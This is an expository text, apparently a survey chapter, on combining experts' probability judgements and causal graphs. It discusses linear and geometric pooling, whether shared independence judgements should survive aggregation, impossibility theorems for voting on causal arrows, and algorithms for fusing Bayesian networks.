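A common complaint about the geometric pool is that if one expert gives an event a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other experts think. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts about the flow of steel through the US economy. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference*, they describe the linear pool as more conservative because it keeps every value that any expert finds plausible. Very small probabilities have a similar effect to zeros. If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.5 and another gives it one in a million, then with equal weights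 the geometric pool, normalized over "yes" and "no", gives it about 0.001, while the linear pool gives it about 0.25.

Whether this is a fault depends partly on how one scores forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden imagine a forecaster who earns the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The forecaster consults several experts and pays each one that expert's own logarithmic score times the expert's weight. If the forecaster reports the geometric pool, the profit is

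log Pr(ω) − [w₁ log Pr₁(ω) + … + wₙ log Prₙ(ω)] = log c

which is the same whatever happens and never negative. Any other report gives some outcome a lower probability and so earns less if that outcome occurs. The geometric pool therefore has the best guaranteed profit. But someone who prefers the quadratic score gets the same guarantee from the linear pool, so the argument only helps those who already prefer the logarithmic score.

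Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the veto. In their model, the experts share a prior distribution, each privately learns a true fact that rules out some states, and each then announces a complete updated distribution. They prove that the geometric pool of these distributions equals the shared prior updated on all the experts' facts. This holds because each expert's probabilities are proportional to the prior on the states that expert has not ruled out, and the weights sum to one, so the pool is proportional to the prior on the states that no expert has ruled out.

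For example, suppose four states are initially equally likely. One expert learns that the truth is state 1, 2 or 3, and another learns that it is state 1 or 4. Together, these facts imply that it is state 1. The geometric pool gives state 1 a probability of 1, while the equal-weight linear pool gives it only 0.42 and spreads the rest over the other three states, each of which one expert has ruled out.

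This is a good defence of vetoes that rest on knowledge, but it applies little to experts like the aid agency's. In this model, two experts who both still consider every state possible have learned nothing, so they must agree completely. The model therefore excludes experts who rule nothing out but disagree about drought.

Pettigrew and Weisberg raise three objections of their own in *Geometric Pooling*. First, harmonic pooling, which uses a harmonic average instead of a geometric one, also recovers the combined evidence. Second, if the experts had different priors, geometric pooling mixes those too, which may not suit someone who wants only the other person's evidence. Third, an expert who can report a complete distribution could more easily report the evidence itself.

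The first objection is weaker if one cares about independence. Harmonic pooling does not preserve the independence of drought and instability even in the two-event example, because it involves sums as well as products.

Experts might instead report probabilities for hypotheses about chances, which are much easier to communicate. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start from the same prior about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives the distribution that would follow from 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool shifts the prior in the right direction but counts only half of the data.

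Raising each person's probabilities to the power of one instead of one half recovers all the data, but only the first time they pool. If the same two people toss and pool again, the earlier tosses count twice. Suppose one sees heads then tails, the other sees tails twice, and they pool after each toss. They end up with the beliefs they would hold after seeing two heads in six tosses, when they saw one in four.

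Another problem with equal-weight geometric pooling is that the result depends on the order in which someone consults several people. If you and Ann both give an event a probability of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.9, you end up at 0.75 if you pool with Ann first and at 0.63 if you pool with Bob first. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue that multiplying the probabilities and then rescaling is the only standard rule for which the order makes no difference. By the proof above, that rule also preserves the independencies in a shared Markov network. However, it violates unanimity, since two people who both give an event 0.8 end up at 0.94.

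### Weights that differ between variables

*Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that the geometric pool depends heavily on the experts' weights. Like the linear pool, the geometric pool normally gives each expert a single weight for the whole model. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) removes this restriction for groups that agree on a graph and disagree only about the probabilities.

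The procedure uses chain graphs, which sort the variables into blocks. Undirected links join variables within a block, and arrows run between blocks without forming cycles. A causal graph is the special case in which every block contains a single variable. For each block, the group takes the geometric pool of the experts' distributions for that block given its parents. The weights can vary from block to block and with the values of the parents. This procedure avoids Genest and Wagner's impossibility theorem because it only has to work for sets of opinions that fit the agreed graph, rather than for every possible set.

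Faria and Smith require that pooling and updating give the same result in either order, but only within each block and only for data that leave the agreed graph intact. Such data separate into pieces that each bear on one block given its parents. The graph must also be decomposable, meaning that any two blocks with arrows into the same third block have an arrow between them. Otherwise, observing a common effect would make its causes dependent and so contradict the graph.

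The aid agency's graph fails this test because no arrow connects drought and instability. Faria and Smith would add one, and they accept that this may lose some information about independence. The loss need not be serious here. If every expert gives instability the same probability with or without a drought, and the weights for instability don't depend on drought, the pooled table also gives instability the same probability either way. In the famine example, drought and instability would keep their probabilities of 0.5 and remain independent. The experts' disagreement would affect only the table for famine, where the probability of famine after both drought and instability would become 0.5.

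But the result depends on the order of the variables. If every pair of *n* variables has an arrow between them, there are *n*! possible orders, each with its own class of pools. Faria and Smith would usually order the variables by time or causation. Pooling before new data arrive gives the same answer as pooling afterwards only if the group updates backwards, from effects to causes, and the weights for each block depend only on its parents. Faria and Smith accept these complications because they see little merit in requiring a pooling rule to operate on whole joint distributions, since that leaves no room for expertise about particular variables.

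## Whether shared independence judgements should bind a group

A group that wants to keep every independence its experts share has to give up averaging, and the geometric pool keeps only some of them. That price is worth paying only if a shared judgement of independence ought to bind the group. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. Experts know what bears on what.
2. In the case at hand, they all agree that two things are unrelated.
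3. A summary of expert opinion should not overrule a view that every expert holds.

### What experts agree on when they agree on independence

Experts often know which variables affect which others, and they know this more securely than they know the probabilities. A climatologist may be quite unsure how likely a drought is next year but confident that elections don't affect rainfall. Laddaga had such knowledge in mind when he held that theory usually determines which events count as independent.

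But some independencies are numerical coincidences. On a roll of a fair die, "even" and "at most four" are independent, because their probabilities are 1/2 and 2/3 and the probability of both is 1/3. An expert who thinks the die is loaded might give the events probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and happen to give 0.42 to both occurring, again the product of the two. Averaging the two experts' probabilities makes the events slightly dependent, but nothing important seems to be lost. In a 2009 conference paper, Wagner therefore looks for methods that preserve only "epistemically significant" independence.

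Experts can also agree that two things are independent while disagreeing about what causes what. Bradley and colleagues describe a group whose members all regard X and Y as independent given Z. Some think that X causes Y through Z, others that Y causes X through Z, and the rest that the three are causally unconnected. For example, X might be conflict, Z a food shortage and Y migration. Everyone agrees that once we know whether there is a shortage, knowing about conflict doesn't help predict migration. Yet ending the conflict would reduce migration only if conflict causes shortages and shortages cause migration. A pooling rule that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish this group from one with a shared causal theory.

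In *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, Genest and Wagner took their impossibility theorem to discredit the whole requirement of preserving shared independence. But the theorem shows only that several conditions conflict, and one could equally well blame the condition that a state's score depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state. Bradley and colleagues reply that a shared independence should survive when it rests on a shared causal judgement, but that others need not. They take the theorem as a reason to agree on a causal graph before pooling any probabilities.

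Their reply deals with the die and with the dispute about migration. It doesn't explain why a group should keep even a well-grounded independence.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose two experts have examined a bent coin. One says that each toss lands heads with probability 0.1, the other says 0.9, and both hold that the tosses are independent. They even have the same causal reason, namely that one toss doesn't affect the next. A gambler who has no idea which expert is right, and gives each an even chance, should give two heads a probability of

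0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

The gambler's probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, and her probability of heads on both tosses is 0.41. After seeing one head, she should therefore give another head a probability of 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. If she treated the tosses as independent, that probability would stay at 0.5.

This dependence reflects her uncertainty about whom to believe, since seeing a head raises her probability that the second expert is right from 0.5 to 0.9. Elkin and Pettigrew think it is sensible to shift weight between experts in this way. If two equally good judges of horses disagree about whether Sugar won yesterday's race, and the newspaper reports that Sugar won, the judge who thought so deserves more weight today.

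A gambler who insisted on independence could not learn from the tosses. Neither expert ever accepted a probability of 0.5 for heads, but the equal-weight geometric pool gives that probability on every toss, even after a hundred heads in a row.

The principle that a summary should not overrule a unanimous view doesn't favour independence here either, because the experts also agree that the two tosses have a 0.82 probability of landing the same way (0.01 plus 0.81 in either case). A group that treats the tosses as independent, with the same chance of heads on each, can match that figure only by setting that chance at 0.1 or 0.9, which means adopting one expert's view entirely. Any compromise between the experts therefore has to overrule a view they share.

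The principle that a group should adopt its experts' shared judgements is more plausible for events than for independence. If every expert is certain that there will be a drought, the group should be too. But independence is a feature of a probability distribution, and someone who is unsure which of several distributions is right need not adopt a distribution with the features those distributions share. For example, both experts give heads a probability far from one half. The gambler agrees that the coin is biased, but because she doesn't know which way, she gives heads a probability of exactly one half.

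She also does not reject what the experts know about causes. If someone placed the coin heads up by hand instead of tossing it, she would learn nothing about its bias and would still give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads. The tosses would also be independent for her if she knew the bias, so they are dependent only in a model that leaves the bias out.

Two tosses of a coin depend on the same unknown bias, so an expert who is right about one is right about the other. This is less clear for drought and instability, since an expert with a good climate model may know little about politics. Suppose again that one expert gives both events a probability of 0.1 and the other gives both 0.9, but that the aid agency thinks being right about drought has nothing to do with being right about instability. Either expert could then be right about either event, so the agency has four equally likely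 cases to consider instead of two. The probability of both events is 0.25, not 0.41, and the events remain independent.

Averaging whole joint distributions, by contrast, amounts to assuming that one of the experts is right about everything. So the coin example shows that a shared independence can sometimes rightly disappear, not that it always should. The agency has to judge whether an expert who proves right to be pessimistic about the rains should then be trusted more about politics.

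### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Welfare economics has a similar debate about unanimous preferences. Under the Pareto principle, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people may share a preference without sharing the reasons for it, which he calls spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a traditional way of life that they dislike. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without disturbing their traditions. Mongin holds that their unanimous wish gives an outside funder no reason to build, since the funder could adopt one group's reasons or the other's but not both.

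*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who may fight a duel that one will win and the other will not survive. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each wants to fight if he puts his own chance of winning above 5/6. Each puts it at 85% or more. They cannot both be right, and if they both accepted the average, 0.5, the duel would be worth −2 to each. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already described experts who all prefer one option although their averaged probabilities and utilities favour another, and he sided with the averages.

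Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow unanimous judgements only about options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. Mongin (2008) applies the idea to yes-or-no judgements and blames a unanimity condition for a theorem whose conclusion is dictatorship.

The experts who disagree about conflict and migration are rather like the duellists, since they reach the same conclusion from incompatible theories. The comparison supports protecting only those independencies that have a shared causal basis. But the two cases differ because if one duellist is right about his chances, the other is making a terrible mistake in wanting to fight, whereas conflict and migration are independent given the shortage if any one of the experts' three theories is right. Their disagreement over causes therefore gives nobody a reason to doubt that prediction, although it matters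 a great deal to anyone who wants to know what ending the conflict would achieve.

A group has some reason to respect a taste simply because all its members share it, but a shared belief in independence matters only as evidence, and other evidence can outweigh it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken.

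Mongin gives an example in which an observer should reject a unanimous probability judgement even though everyone reasoned perfectly. An urn contains black and white balls, with, say, one in ten white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling anyone its colour. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total must be two, which is even.

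Private evidence can undermine a shared independence judgement too. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins out of sight, tells one expert how the third coin landed, and tells another whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Neither expert has learned anything about the first two coins, so both regard them as independent. Yet anyone who knew both facts could work out whether the first two coins match. No pooling rule could recover this from the experts' probabilities for those two coins, since these are the same whatever the experts heard. The experts would have to share their evidence. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly notes that the restricted condition for following unanimous preferences can contradict what everyone would prefer after properly pooling their private information.

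Restricting unanimity in this way also does not protect independence. Gilboa and colleagues prove that their condition holds exactly when society's utilities and probabilities are weighted sums of the individuals' utilities and probabilities, respectively. The weights on the probabilities add up to one, and if none is negative, the result is a linear pool. So a society that disregards spurious agreement about what to do still averages its members' beliefs, and therefore loses independencies that they share for good reasons.

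### Disagreement between peers

In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) ask how two people should revise their opinions when they disagree and regard each other as peers, meaning equally competent, impartial and able to assess the evidence. On the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. They consider a condition that forbids the revision from reversing the peers' shared judgements about which propositions are dependent or independent, conditionally or otherwise, and from creating new disagreements about them.

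Simple averaging violates this condition even when the peers agree that two propositions are *dependent*, as their example shows:

| | p and q | p alone | q alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Peer 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Learning p lowers the probability of q from 0.40 to 0.33 for Peer 1 and from 0.70 to 0.69 for Peer 2. But after averaging, learning p raises the probability of q from 0.55 to 0.59. As with the coin, the new evidence favours one peer, here Peer 2, and this outweighs the slight negative dependence that both peers accept.

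One of Jehle and Fitelson's two arguments for their condition is that judgements of dependence express what counts as evidence for what, and peers who agree about that shouldn't stop agreeing because they disagree about probabilities. This is plausible if the peers only want to know how p bears on q. But once they are unsure which of them is right, p is also evidence about who is right, and it would be odd to ignore it.

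Jehle and Fitelson's other argument concerns Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Those who would take both reason that the contents are already fixed. In Bayesian terms, whether the million is there is independent of the agent's choice, given the right causal hypothesis. Jehle and Fitelson object that averaging probabilities with a peer could lead such a person to take only the closed box, even though the two never disagreed about causes.

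Suppose, using the coin's numbers, that given the causal hypothesis one peer assigns probability 0.9 both to the agent's taking one box and to the million's being there, and the other assigns 0.1 to each. In the average of their distributions, the million has a probability of 0.82 if the agent takes one box and 0.18 if she takes both. Someone who used these figures would value taking one box at $820,000 and taking both at $181,000.

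However, the agent can avoid this by including which peer is right in her causal hypothesis. Given the fuller hypothesis, the million is again independent of her choice, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. She is misled by the averaged probabilities only if she forgets that the correlation comes from her uncertainty about which peer is right.

For those who still want the condition, Jehle and Fitelson show that rules that only approximately split the difference can satisfy it, at least with two basic propositions. These rules also give the same result whether the peers update before or after revising. In the example above, some probabilities must differ from the exact average by about 0.06, and in other cases by more than 0.1. The peers also cannot always end up with the same probabilities and move equally far, so they have to choose between the two. Jehle and Fitelson call such rules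 tenable but not necessarily desirable.

Wagner proves that, with a few exceptions, equal-weight peers cannot preserve every shared independence if they pool each state separately and their rule must handle every possible set of opinions. His conference paper compares that last requirement to Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice, where one rule must work for all possible preferences. An older tradition in welfare economics, from Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, starts from the preferences people actually have. Peers who follow that tradition need a rule only for their actual opinions, and can decide which independencies matter to them. If they want to keep drought and instability independent, for instance, they could average their probabilities for each event and multiply the averages.

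### Summaries, beliefs and decisions

Wagner notes that what one can reasonably demand of a pooled distribution depends on its purpose. It might, for example, be a rough summary of opinion, a compromise for a group decision, or the revised belief of someone who has heard the experts.

The case for preserving shared independence judgements is strongest when the aim is to summarise the experts' views. If the aid agency gave its donors a distribution in which drought predicts instability, it would misrepresent what its experts think. But the agency could report each expert's probabilities instead of a single distribution, and add that the experts all regard the two events as unrelated. This would be more accurate than any pooled distribution.

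The experts' agreement is evidence for someone forming her own belief, and how she should use it depends on how she thinks their reliability varies between topics. Elkin and Pettigrew concede that, in purely epistemic terms, Lehrer and Wagner may be right that losing independence does no harm.

They think it matters more when a group has to act. They support this with a betting argument that goes back to Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, which Elkin and Wheeler have adapted to disagreement between peers. Bill gives heads on a biased coin a probability of 0.25 and rain 0.7, while Sue gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both think the coin and the weather are independent, and they average their probabilities. A bookmaker buys four bets from them, each of which pays $1,000 on a different combination of coin and weather. Bill and Sue take two of the prices from their averaged joint distribution. They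 get the other two by multiplying their averaged probabilities for the coin and the weather, because they still think the two are independent. They collect $947.50 and are certain to pay out $1,000.

Bill and Sue lose money because they mix two incompatible sets of probabilities. Their four prices would have added up to $1,000 if they had taken all of them from the averaged joint distribution or found all of them by multiplying. The argument shows that a group should bet on one coherent set of probabilities, but not that this set must preserve independence.

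Preserving independence can also make a group act against the wishes of all its members. The company board that used the geometric pool, for example, turned down a bet on its factories that every member wanted to take. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1995 theorem by Mongin, which implies that linear pools are the only rules returning a single distribution that always avoid such conflicts when members value the outcomes alike. Linear pools lose shared independencies unless one member has all the weight, so among these rules only a dictatorship can guarantee that a group respects both its members' unanimous preferences and their unanimous judgements of independence.

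## Voting on causal arrows

Bradley and colleagues propose a method known as two-stage aggregation. In the first stage, each expert submits a causal graph, and a rule combines these graphs into one without using any probabilities.

Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with a fuller version of the famine example. The aid agency consults three experts, who agree that the relevant variables are rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. They also agree that rainfall affects yields and that yields affect famine, but they disagree about conflict. Expert 1 thinks it causes famine directly. Expert 2 thinks it causes famine only by disrupting farming and so reducing crop yields. Expert 3 thinks it does both, since conflict also disrupts food distribution.

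A simple way to merge these graphs is to vote on each arrow separately:

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall → yields | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Yields → famine | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Conflict → famine | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Conflict → yields | no | yes | yes | 2 |

All four arrows have a majority, so the agency ends up with Expert 3's graph. The graph has no cycles, so the agency can go on to the probabilities.

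### How a majority can vote for a cycle

Now suppose the experts hold different views. They still agree that rainfall affects yields, but they vote on three other arrows as follows:

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields → famine | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Famine → conflict | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Conflict → yields | no | yes | yes | 2 |

No expert's graph contains a cycle, because each expert leaves out one of the three arrows. But a majority supports each arrow, so the group's graph runs from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields. The agency can't build a Bayesian network on this graph, because the factorisation needs an order in which causes come before their effects.

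This is a version of Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) treats a voter's ranking as a graph with an arrow from each candidate to every candidate ranked lower. If three voters rank the candidates x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

Majority voting is one of the threshold rules, which accept an arrow if at least *k* of the *n* experts draw it. The union rule sets *k* to 1, so it keeps every arrow that anyone draws. It creates cycles even more easily than majority voting, because two experts are enough. If one thinks that conflict lowers yields and the other thinks that poor yields cause conflict, the merged graph contains both arrows.

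The intersection rule sets *k* at *n* and keeps only the arrows that every expert draws. It never produces a cycle, since its graph is part of every expert's graph, but it may keep very few arrows. In the second set of votes, it keeps only the arrow from rainfall to yields. In the first, it drops both arrows from conflict, so the agency's graph shows no connection between conflict and famine, although all three experts think conflict helps cause famine.

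### The impossibility theorem

A more sophisticated rule might do better. Bradley and colleagues consider four conditions that one might want it to meet:

- **Universal domain**: the rule accepts every possible combination of acyclic graphs from the experts.
- **Acyclicity**: the resulting graph never contains a cycle.
- **Unbiasedness**: whether the result has an arrow from V to W depends only on which experts draw that arrow (the independence requirement), and the rule does not favour having the arrow over not having it, or the reverse (the neutrality requirement).
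- **Non-dictatorship**: there is no fixed expert whose graph is always the result.

Their Theorem 1 states that if there are three or more variables, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

The independence requirement is the graph version of event-wise independence, and neither concerns whether the variables are independent of one another. Neutrality means that if every expert switched sides about an arrow, the group would switch too. Majority voting among an odd number of experts is neutral, but a two-thirds threshold is not, because the group would reject an arrow with 60% support and still reject it if everyone switched sides and support fell to 40%.

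The theorem follows from a more general result about judgment aggregation, which studies how groups can combine yes-or-no judgments on logically connected claims. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) give the example of a group that votes on three claims: that it can afford a budget deficit, that it should spend more on education if it can afford a deficit, and that it should spend more on education. Majorities may accept the first two claims but reject the third, even though it follows from them. In a causal graph, each possible arrow is a claim, and the claims are connected because nobody can consistently accept every arrow in a cycle.

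The proof for causal graphs is fairly short. A set of experts "wins" for an arrow if the rule accepts the arrow when exactly those experts draw it. By neutrality, for any set of experts, either that set or the set of all other experts wins, but not both.

1. Any set that wins for V → W must share a member with any set that wins for W → V. If they had no member in common, each set could draw its own arrow without any expert drawing both, and the group's graph would contain a cycle. So the empty set never wins, and hence the set of all experts always does.
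2. In the same way, if three sets win for the three arrows of the cycle V → W → U → V, some expert belongs to all three. Since the set of all experts wins for U → V, any winning sets for V → W and W → U must overlap. A set that wins for V → W therefore also wins for W → U, because otherwise the remaining experts would win for W → U, and they don't overlap with it. Repeating this for other cycles shows that the same sets win for every arrow.
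3. If two sets win, so does their overlap. Otherwise everyone outside the overlap would win, and these three winning sets would have no member in common.
4. The overlap of all the winning sets therefore wins too, so it can't be empty. Suppose it contained two experts, Ann and Bob. Ann alone would not win, since Bob belongs to every winning set, so everyone except Ann would win. But Ann also belongs to every winning set. The overlap must therefore be a single expert, and the group accepts an arrow exactly when that expert draws it.

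Theorem 1 resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which states that if there are at least three candidates, a rule for merging rankings must be dictatorial if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two. Endriss and Grandi prove a generalisation that covers many kinds of graph. Arrow's theorem does not need neutrality, because a full ranking must place one of any two candidates above the other. Theorem 1 does need it, because a causal graph can leave two variables unconnected, and the intersection rule would satisfy all the remaining conditions.

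### Restricting the experts' disagreements

A group could avoid the theorem by giving up acyclicity or by letting one expert dictate the causal graph. Bradley and colleagues do not favour giving up acyclicity, since most accounts of causation assume it. They think a dictator may sometimes be an acceptable compromise if the group trusts one expert to draw the graph. The group can still pool everyone's probabilities afterwards.

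Another option is to give up universal domain. Suppose the experts agree on the order in which the variables occur, and agree that a cause must come strictly before its effect. Then every arrow points forward in time, so no threshold rule, including the union rule, can create a cycle. This seems the best solution where it is available, because the group can settle the order before anyone draws a graph and then choose any threshold.

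The agency may also be able to break the cycle of yields, famine and conflict by treating each year's harvest as a separate variable. Perhaps a poor harvest causes famine this year, the famine causes conflict, and the conflict disrupts planting for next year's harvest. The three arrows then lead from one harvest to the next and don't form a cycle. But this makes the model larger, and it won't resolve a dispute over whether conflict causes famine or famine causes conflict within the same season.

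Majority voting is also safe if the experts' views are "unidimensionally aligned". This means that one can line up the experts from left to right so that, for each possible arrow, all those who draw it are on one side of all those who don't. With an odd number of experts, the supporters of an arrow then form a majority exactly when they include the expert in the middle. The majority graph is therefore the middle expert's graph, which has no cycles. (With an even number, it is the intersection of the two middle experts' graphs.)

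The original famine example is aligned if the experts stand in the order 1, 3, 2. Experts 1 and 3, on the left, draw the arrow from conflict to famine, and Experts 3 and 2, on the right, draw the one from conflict to yields. The vote returned Expert 3's graph because Expert 3 is in the middle. The cyclic example cannot be aligned because each pair of experts supports a different arrow, so in any order the two experts at the ends share an arrow that the middle expert does not draw.

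Alignment helps explain why majority voting often works, but it is less useful as a safeguard. A group can't tell whether its experts are aligned until it has seen their graphs, and by then it could check the majority graph for cycles directly.

### Supermajorities

A group that has to accept any set of graphs could instead give up neutrality and require more than a simple majority for each arrow. Bradley and colleagues show that a threshold rule guarantees an acyclic result if and only if the threshold is above (*m* − 1)/*m* of the experts, where *m* is the number of variables. With four variables, the threshold must be above three quarters.

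This is because every expert leaves out at least one arrow of any four-arrow cycle, so *n* experts cast at most 3*n* votes for its four arrows combined. The arrows therefore can't all have the support of more than three quarters of the experts. For shorter cycles, the limit is lower. Requiring only three quarters wouldn't rule out a four-arrow cycle, because four experts could each leave out a different arrow, which would give every arrow three votes.

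*Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) uses the same bound to merge graphs that algorithms have estimated from data, and notes that a lower threshold is enough if long cycles are impossible. For example, if nobody thinks that anything in the model affects rainfall, no cycle can include rainfall, and the aid agency needs only a majority of more than two thirds.

The threshold is still very high. With four variables, an arrow needs the support of 4 out of 5 experts, or 16 out of 20. With 20 variables, it needs all 20 experts. The rule requires unanimity whenever there are at least as many variables as experts, as in the famine example.

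Other rules that treat all arrows alike face a similar problem. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, study graphs whose arrows show which arguments attack which. They consider rules that judge each arrow separately, treat all arrows alike and preserve acyclicity. They prove that if there are at least as many arguments as people, any such rule lets at least one person veto any arrow. The same proof works for causal graphs.

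Requiring different numbers of votes for different arrows can avoid a veto. Chen and Endriss give an example with two people and two arguments, in which the arrow from A to B needs one vote and the arrow from B to A needs two. If the aid agency had a likely time order but wasn't sure of it, it could require unanimity for arrows that go backwards in this order. Any cycle would include at least one backward arrow, which every expert must have drawn for it to be accepted. Each expert would then have to leave out at least one of the cycle's forward arrows to keep their own model free of cycles. With four variables, a cycle has at most three forward arrows, so forward arrows would need only more than two thirds of the votes instead of three quarters.

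*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) rejects neutrality in favour of a method that merges only compatible models. A high voting threshold also makes sense when algorithms have estimated the graphs from the same data, because the arrows that make up cycles tend not to appear consistently across estimates. It is harder to justify for experts, because a minority may know something that the others don't. Leaving out an arrow also amounts to claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another, and the group then has to build that claim into its probabilities even if most of its experts reject it.

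### Letting the arrows depend on one another

The remaining option is to drop the independence requirement and let the decision about one arrow depend on votes about others. A sequential priority rule goes through the possible arrows one at a time in a fixed order. It rejects any arrow that would complete a cycle with arrows already accepted, and puts the others to a vote.

In the cyclic example, this rule accepts the first two of the three disputed arrows and rejects the last, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the arrow from yields to famine comes last, the agency's graph implies that better harvests would not help prevent famine, although two of the three experts think they would. The group could reduce this discretion by starting with the arrows that have the most support, but that doesn't help here because all three have two votes.

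A distance-based rule does not need an order. It measures the distance between two graphs by counting the possible arrows on which they disagree, and chooses an acyclic graph with the smallest total distance from the experts' graphs. Each expert who disagrees with the chosen graph about an arrow adds one to the total, so if the majority graph is acyclic, no other graph has a smaller total. Otherwise, the rule breaks every cycle in the majority graph by removing a set of arrows with the smallest total margin of votes.

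This compromise is sensible but not always unique. In the cyclic example, removing any one of the three disputed arrows leaves a graph with a total distance of 4, so the group needs a way to break the tie. Each of the three tied graphs is one expert's graph.

Distance-based rules are also hard to compute for large graphs. A computer can easily check all 543 acyclic graphs on four variables, but the number of graphs grows extremely fast as variables are added. Approximate methods are faster. For example, *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) takes a weighted vote on arrows and then removes some to break the cycles.

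Endriss and Grandi mention an alternative that takes much less computation: returning the graph of the most representative expert, such as the one closest to the majority graph. The result is always acyclic because the expert's own graph is. The rule isn't dictatorial, since a different expert may be the most representative next time. However, it takes the whole graph from one person, so the agency might have to accept a climatologist's view of politics to get their view of rainfall.

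### When every arrow fails but everyone agrees on the effect

Bradley and colleagues describe another problem with voting on each arrow separately, which can arise even when there is no risk of a cycle. Suppose three experts all think that drought causes migration, but one thinks it does so through crop failure, another through conflict and the third through falling wages. Together they draw six different arrows, and each arrow gets one vote out of three. Majority voting rejects them all, so the group's graph implies that drought has no effect on migration, even though all three experts think it does.

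Minimising distance also rejects all six arrows, because including any one of them means disagreeing with two experts and omitting it means disagreeing with only one. A priority order with majority voting rejects them too. The union rule keeps all three routes from drought to migration and creates no cycle here. Returning a single expert's graph keeps only one route, whichever expert is chosen. Bradley and colleagues take such cases as a reason to depart quite far from the independence requirement, but they don't propose a solution of their own.

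An arrow stands for a direct effect, and whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables are in the model. If the group left out crop failure, conflict and wages, all three experts would vote for an arrow from drought to migration. The result of the vote can therefore depend on who chooses the variables. In the original famine example, an agency that required unanimity would find no link between conflict and famine if its model included crop yields, but would accept an arrow from conflict to famine if it left them out.

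## Algorithms for finding a consensus graph

Bradley and colleagues treat each arrow as a causal claim. Most computer scientists who merge graphs care about the independencies that a graph implies, because these keep a Bayesian network small enough to use. A missing arrow implies an independence, and adding an arrow can only remove implied independencies. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables therefore implies no independence that an expert could reject, but it needs as many numbers as the full joint distribution. The problem is to find a graph with as few arrows as possible that implies only independencies that enough experts accept.

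Matzkevich and Abramson (2013), in *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks*, let the group decide how many experts must agree on an independence before the group accepts it. Any threshold short of unanimity can cause problems. Suppose three experts each think famine has a single cause, but one names drought, another conflict and the third falling wages. For each cause, two of the three experts think famine is independent of it. Under majority rule, the group accepts all three independencies, and any graph that includes them all leaves famine with no causes. Later work on fusion mostly requires unanimity.

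### Fusing two graphs by reversing arrows

Combining the arrows of two acyclic graphs can create a cycle. *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets* (Matzkevich and Abramson, 2013), which first appeared in 1992, avoids this by reversing some of the arrows first. By Bayes' rule, one can turn A → B into B → A without implying any new independence if one also adds arrows from A's parents to B and from B's other parents to A.

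The algorithm starts with the first expert's graph and gives each variable a level. Variables without parents are at level 0, and the level of any other variable is the length of the longest path of arrows leading to it. The algorithm then works through the second expert's arrows:

1. It reverses each arrow that runs from a higher level to a lower one, and adds the result to the merged graph. Any extra arrows that the reversal creates join the second expert's arrows and go through the same steps.
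2. It adds the arrows that already run from a lower level to a higher one.
3. It adds arrows between variables on the same level one at a time, starting with the highest level, and updates the levels as it goes.

Each further expert's graph can then be fused with the result in turn. If the first graph is of similar size to the one being added, the running time grows at most with the cube of the number of variables in the added graph.

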